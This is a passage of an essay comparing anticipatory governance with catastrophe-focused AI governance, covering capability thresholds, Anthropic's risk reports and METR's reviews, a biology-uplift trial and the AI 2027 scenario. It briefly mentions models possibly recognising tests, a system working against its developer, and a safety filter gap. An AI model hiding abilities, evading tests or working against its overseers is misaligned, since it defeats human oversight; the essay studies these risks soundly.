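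Nordmann's scepticism has held up better on ageing and molecular assemblers. Nobody has stopped ageing or built an assembler, and anyone who had spent the past two decades writing rules for them would have accomplished little. In 2007 human-level AI could look just as fantastical. The way to tell these technologies apart was to keep checking what researchers could do, but Congress ordered its study of self-assembly only once. Reviewers could have checked every three years whether anyone had produced the demonstrations that the 2006 committee found missing. Another check is worthwhile now that scientists use AI to design new proteins, because the committee reported that many biotechnologists expected biological systems to become the basis of future manufacturing.

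## How catastrophe-focused AI governance differs in method

People working on catastrophe-focused AI governance start from an extreme harm, such as an engineered pandemic, and work back to the tests, limits and safeguards that would prevent it. Regular checks on AI progress are central to this approach, whereas Congress never ordered regular checks on progress towards molecular manufacturing. The approach developed largely separately from anticipatory governance, though a few people knew both fields well enough to compare them.

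### A call between two fields

In April 2014 Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, called Miles Brundage, who was then Guston's doctoral student. He wanted to know whether responsible innovation could help to reduce the risk of global catastrophes from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Miles Brundage*, recorded how the two fields differed:

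| | Future of Humanity Institute | Responsible innovation and related fields |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Often twenty years or more | Current issues and shorter periods |
| Unit of analysis | The consequences of a few technologies | How to bring social and ethical concerns into research in general |
| Aim | Analysis of specific risks, with recommendations | Institutions that can govern new technologies |
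| Cases examined | The worst | Often the median |

For a laboratory that alters viruses, the median case might be years of useful work with a few minor accidents, while the worst case is a pandemic. Better gloves and training would reduce the accidents but do little to stop an employee who wanted to start a pandemic.

These differences are connected. Researchers who doubt that anyone can foresee the world in twenty years try to build institutions that cope well with surprises. This approach is sensible if societies can recover from their mistakes, but people who study human extinction can't assume they will.

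Brundage thought each field lacked something. Technology assessors had no framework for very small, unorganised groups that might threaten everyone. Social scientists also tended to explain apocalyptic predictions rather than try to prevent the dangers they described. He attributed this partly to ignorance of the institute's arguments and partly to a long history of failed forecasts. Many had taken the argument between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against thinking too far ahead.

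The institute could learn from social scientists how technologies change and which parts of that change are not inevitable. Brundage suggested that general frameworks for responsible innovation might help reduce catastrophic risks but might not be enough over a longer period. He valued them mainly as a source of good questions, which people would have to adapt to each technology.

This was the view of one student, who said he did not know all of the fields closely. He later joined the institute and tried foresight methods there. For AI, the difference in time horizon has since shrunk, because many people who worry about catastrophe now expect dangerous systems within a few years, but the difference in focus between worst and median cases remains.

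### Working back from a disaster

AI companies have turned the concern with worst cases into a procedure. It has five steps, shown here with an attack on an electricity grid:

1. Describe a path to extreme harm. A criminal group uses an AI model to cut off a country's power for weeks.
2. Find the abilities that the path requires. The model would have to discover unknown flaws in control software, exploit them, and keep working for days with little expert help.
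3. Test models for those abilities. Evaluators give a model similar software on isolated computers and see how far it gets.
4. Set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards will apply. Here it might be breaking into the software without an expert's help. The developer should choose the level before seeing the results.
5. Attach safeguards. The developer might block dangerous requests, check customers' identities, protect the model from theft, or delay its release until these measures are ready.

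The procedure avoids some of the difficulty of estimating tiny probabilities. Nobody has to agree on the chance of a national blackout, because the developer acts when a model shows the ability to cause one. The procedure also answers part of Nordmann's objection to speculation, since the tests concern systems that exist.

A company that sets a threshold for its AI models says publicly, in advance, what it will do if a model exceeds it. Most of the nanotechnology methods did not tie findings to actions in this way. British applicants who listed a danger in a risk register, for example, usually kept their grant and did not change their plans.

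Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Because the policies have no known link to nanotechnology, they count as parallel practice.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds of increasing severity. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development.

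The companies that write these policies can also weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the new version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value in such an uncertain field, but a promise that a company can revise when it becomes burdensome is much weaker than a rule.

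### An outside review of the company's argument

Tests alone cannot show that a model is safe, so developers also write long arguments about risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals. Its reasons were that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knew about would do little harm, that severe unknown faults were very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably stop some of the remaining dangers. The company also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

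According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It had also found that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A company can therefore cross a threshold, announce the right safeguard and still fail to run it properly.

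METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the argument about harmful goals in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

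If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the reassurance will last only until they improve. The finding also makes it more important to know when a model has crossed a threshold, which is getting harder. Anthropic's best tests of whether models can do AI research were no longer informative because the models did so well on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

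### A six-week delay

Holding back a model is the most expensive safeguard, and companies seldom do it. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

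Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it would do little to postpone danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thought this slightly too low. The main reason for the short delay is probably that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods.

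Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. He estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks. The wait would apply to every new model, so its effects would add up. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would add about two months.

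These figures come from a simulation with very uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also don't measure whether the training delay achieved the purpose Amodei gave for it. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if it prevented thieves from stealing the model, even if dangerous abilities arrived on almost the same date. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know what security and alignment standard Anthropic had set and whether it had met that standard by January.

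Amodei presented the delay as the result of a higher standard the company had chosen, not as an automatic response to a model crossing a threshold. The delay shows that a leading developer will give something up for safety, but the decision still depended on its managers.

### Could a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

The approaches differ in practice when, for example, a company is about to release a model that knows a great deal about biology and someone asks whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

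Evaluators who start from catastrophe would break the task into broad stages, such as planning, getting materials and laboratory work, and look for the stages where a novice would normally fail. They would then measure the difference between novices who have the model and novices who do not, which specialists call "uplift". If the uplift were large enough, the developer would filter the model's answers or restrict who could use it.

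Anthropic followed roughly this course in May 2025. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The trial scored only written plans, so it did not test whether people could carry out the work in a laboratory.

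Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

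Only nine people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four had used AI (5.2 per cent of their group) and five had not (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

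The trial therefore does not show that AI fails to help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. So few actually finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be the hardest parts for a real attacker.

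The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show people what to do with their hands. Over time, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models also recommended wrong materials and gave incorrect genetic sequences, errors that a novice may not know enough to notice.

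The two approaches would use this evidence differently:

| | Catastrophe-focused approach | Anticipatory governance |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much closer could this model bring a novice to a weapon? | What kind of biological help do people want from AI, and how should society prepare for misuse? |
| People consulted | Specialists in biological weapons, viruses and national security | Biologists, students, patients, health agencies, suppliers and members of the public |
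| What triggers action | A test result at or near the threshold | A concern that a funder, developer or regulator agrees to act on |
| What it could miss | Harm to useful research, and weaknesses outside the company | A rare attacker, and technical dangers that nobody should describe in public |

An evaluator concerned with catastrophe would focus most on the top of the plausible range, 2.62, and on improvements in the models since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Amodei has said that Anthropic has seen worrying results in its own trials and has blocked what may have been attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

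A citizens' panel might ask instead why a student at a small college should lose homework help because a filter cannot tell her from an attacker. It might also ask whether companies that sell genetic material check their customers, and whether hospitals could cope with an outbreak. Many biosecurity specialists care about these questions too, but a developer's threshold leads mainly to changes in the developer's own model.

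The panel could not safely hear the details of an attack, so it would have to trust specialists about the size of the danger. The trial gives some reason for caution, because specialists and experienced forecasters in a related study had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

### Slow methods and irreversible harm

The most serious criticism of anticipatory governance is that it is too slow and weak for irreversible harms. A panel that meets for a month and reports to an official who has no duty to reply can do some good on a subject like sunscreen, but it offers much less protection against a pandemic, because a society cannot wait for the first one before adjusting its policy.

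Andrew Maynard took up this problem in a 2025 report on responsible innovation, starting from AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research until, during 2027, its systems far surpass human researchers. China is racing to catch up, and the company discovers that one of its systems is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though a very small group holds most of the power.

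Unlike the NanoFutures scenes, AI 2027 tells one detailed story with dates and presents it as a best guess. The detail and dates make it vivid and easier to check against events, but readers may forget how many steps have to go as described for the story to come true.

The report, which OpenAI's Deep Research tool drafted for the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, is dated 5 April, two days after the scenario appeared. According to the report, methods that need time and openness could not keep up with companies making secret breakthroughs every month. Its suggested additions include AI arms control treaties, an international inspection agency, licences for very large training runs, and devices that shut down a model if it behaves dangerously.

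The report tested responsible innovation only as a thought experiment. The tool compared a story with published principles, and nobody tried a method under time pressure. A model made by one of the companies under discussion wrote the first draft, so readers should check the report's account of the industry. Parts of that account were already out of date. For example, it describes the European Union's AI Act as a proposal, though the Act had been in force since August 2024.

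Even so, the argument about speed is good, and the Arizona State centre's two-year study of brain technology supports it. Defenders of anticipatory governance can reply that some of its methods are binding. A stage-gate held up the SPICE balloon test, for example, and a government could require the same kind of gate before a large training run.

They can also point out that good evidence takes time in either tradition. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time companies had released better models. A quick test of a model's knowledge would have been ready sooner but might have overstated the danger. Such delays matter less for general preparation, because a health agency that can detect an unfamiliar disease quickly will be useful whichever model an attacker used, and even if the disease has nothing to do with AI.

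### Narrow questions and dependent evaluators

Critics of the catastrophe-focused approach complain that it is too narrow, is run by experts, and depends on the companies it is meant to restrain. Anthropic's risk report, for example, covers dangerous weapons, harmful goals and AI that speeds up its own development, but not lost jobs or misleading information. Sherman's AI bill has a similarly narrow focus on machines with dangerous traits.

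Seth Lazar, the philosopher who proposed a "technological horizon", argues in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people who study only the worst outcomes have no advice for the likelier worlds in which humanity survives but society changes permanently. He also notes that when language models became good at writing, some people predicted that fake content would destroy democracy, but its effect on the many elections of 2024 was much smaller than they had feared.

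Defenders of a narrow method usually argue that it can be thorough. A team testing whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons should not have to work out the future of employment first, and other institutions can study that. This is fair as long as those institutions exist and have funding. Relying on experts is also partly unavoidable, because publishing the details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But experts can keep their methods secret without deciding how much risk everyone else should accept, which is a question about values.

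Dependence on developers is harder to defend. When METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so it checked the argument more than the facts behind it.

METR had much better access for a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers had less evidence with which to judge its findings. Anthropic shared extensive private information about how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders had to accept them largely on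 trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because they are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who investigates such claims at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Those scientists would also be harmed by a catastrophe, but would gain much less than the companies' employees from faster AI development. Publication would also show which evaluators were careful and which were too friendly to the companies hosting them. Winner raised much the same worry about ethicists in 2003.

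Outside review has had some influence even on these terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version accordingly. Law is also starting to reduce companies' freedom. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The companies still choose most of their own thresholds, so the law can hold them to their commitments but does little to ensure that those commitments are adequate.

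### Warning signs and public debate

Some researchers have tried to have experts identify a danger and the public decide how to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made the fullest early proposal of this kind in *Artificial Canaries*. Both worked at institutes concerned with catastrophic risk, but they drew openly on participatory technology assessment, the tradition behind the nanotechnology panels. They drew more on that wider tradition than on nanotechnology in particular.

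Cremer and Whittlestone designed a method to give early warning of major changes in AI, as canaries once warned miners of poisonous gas by collapsing before people did. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it, and look for the ones that matter most. A milestone is a good canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if all later milestones depend on it.

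One of their two examples was the manipulation of voters. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. Interviewees might say that voters stop talking once they realise they are chatting with a machine. Specialists in language and machine learning would then map the advances that could make a machine more convincing, and pick out the one that would make most of the others possible. When that advance arrived, a citizens' panel could discuss what to do while there was still time to act.

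AI has since overcome that obstacle. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Convincing conversation would therefore have been a sensible canary, but AI's modest effect on the 2024 elections shows that a new ability alone is not enough to predict how much harm will follow. A panel of voters and campaign workers could help to judge the likely harm, because they know how people decide how to vote.

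The other example was AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for work. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to list the milestones but drew the map themselves, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. They suggested three canaries, including "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information arrives.

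Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that the map could be wrong, and that a good one could help companies find the quickest route to the technology. A canary might also come too late if one breakthrough led to the next within weeks. Their method does not help anyone choose which event to worry about, and they suggested that citizens might do this. Citizens would then be involved before experts had framed the problem, a chance the NanoJury jurors had only with their first topic. Cremer and Whittlestone republished the proposal in a 2024 anthology on global risk, but no government or company is known to have used the whole method.

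More recent proposals combine parts of the two approaches. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) proposes an observatory to monitor an industry where accidents can be catastrophic, and also to challenge that industry's vision of the future. The paper calls this vision purely technocratic and says it may leave people no role in safety. Lazar suggests preparing something like standard operating procedures for very powerful AI that officials could adapt at short notice. This resembles the institutional capacity Brundage described in 2014, but is meant for a particular technology.

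Embedded evaluators may be the most practical way to combine the two approaches. Amodei wants the law to require leading companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The arrangement resembles placing social scientists in nanotechnology laboratories, though there is no known link between the two. An evaluator present during training could notice a questionable decision months before testers receive the finished model. Evaluators are there to check whether safeguards work, while Schuurbiers also asked researchers why they were doing the work at all, but a company could host both evaluators and social scientists.

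For the biology question, a full combination would have each group do what it does best. A citizens' panel could consider how much extra risk is worth accepting for better medical research, and which users should have access to a less restricted model. Specialists would turn the panel's answer into a threshold and run the tests in private. A regulator would commit in advance to act on the result, because the main failure of the nanotechnology panels was that nobody had to follow their advice.
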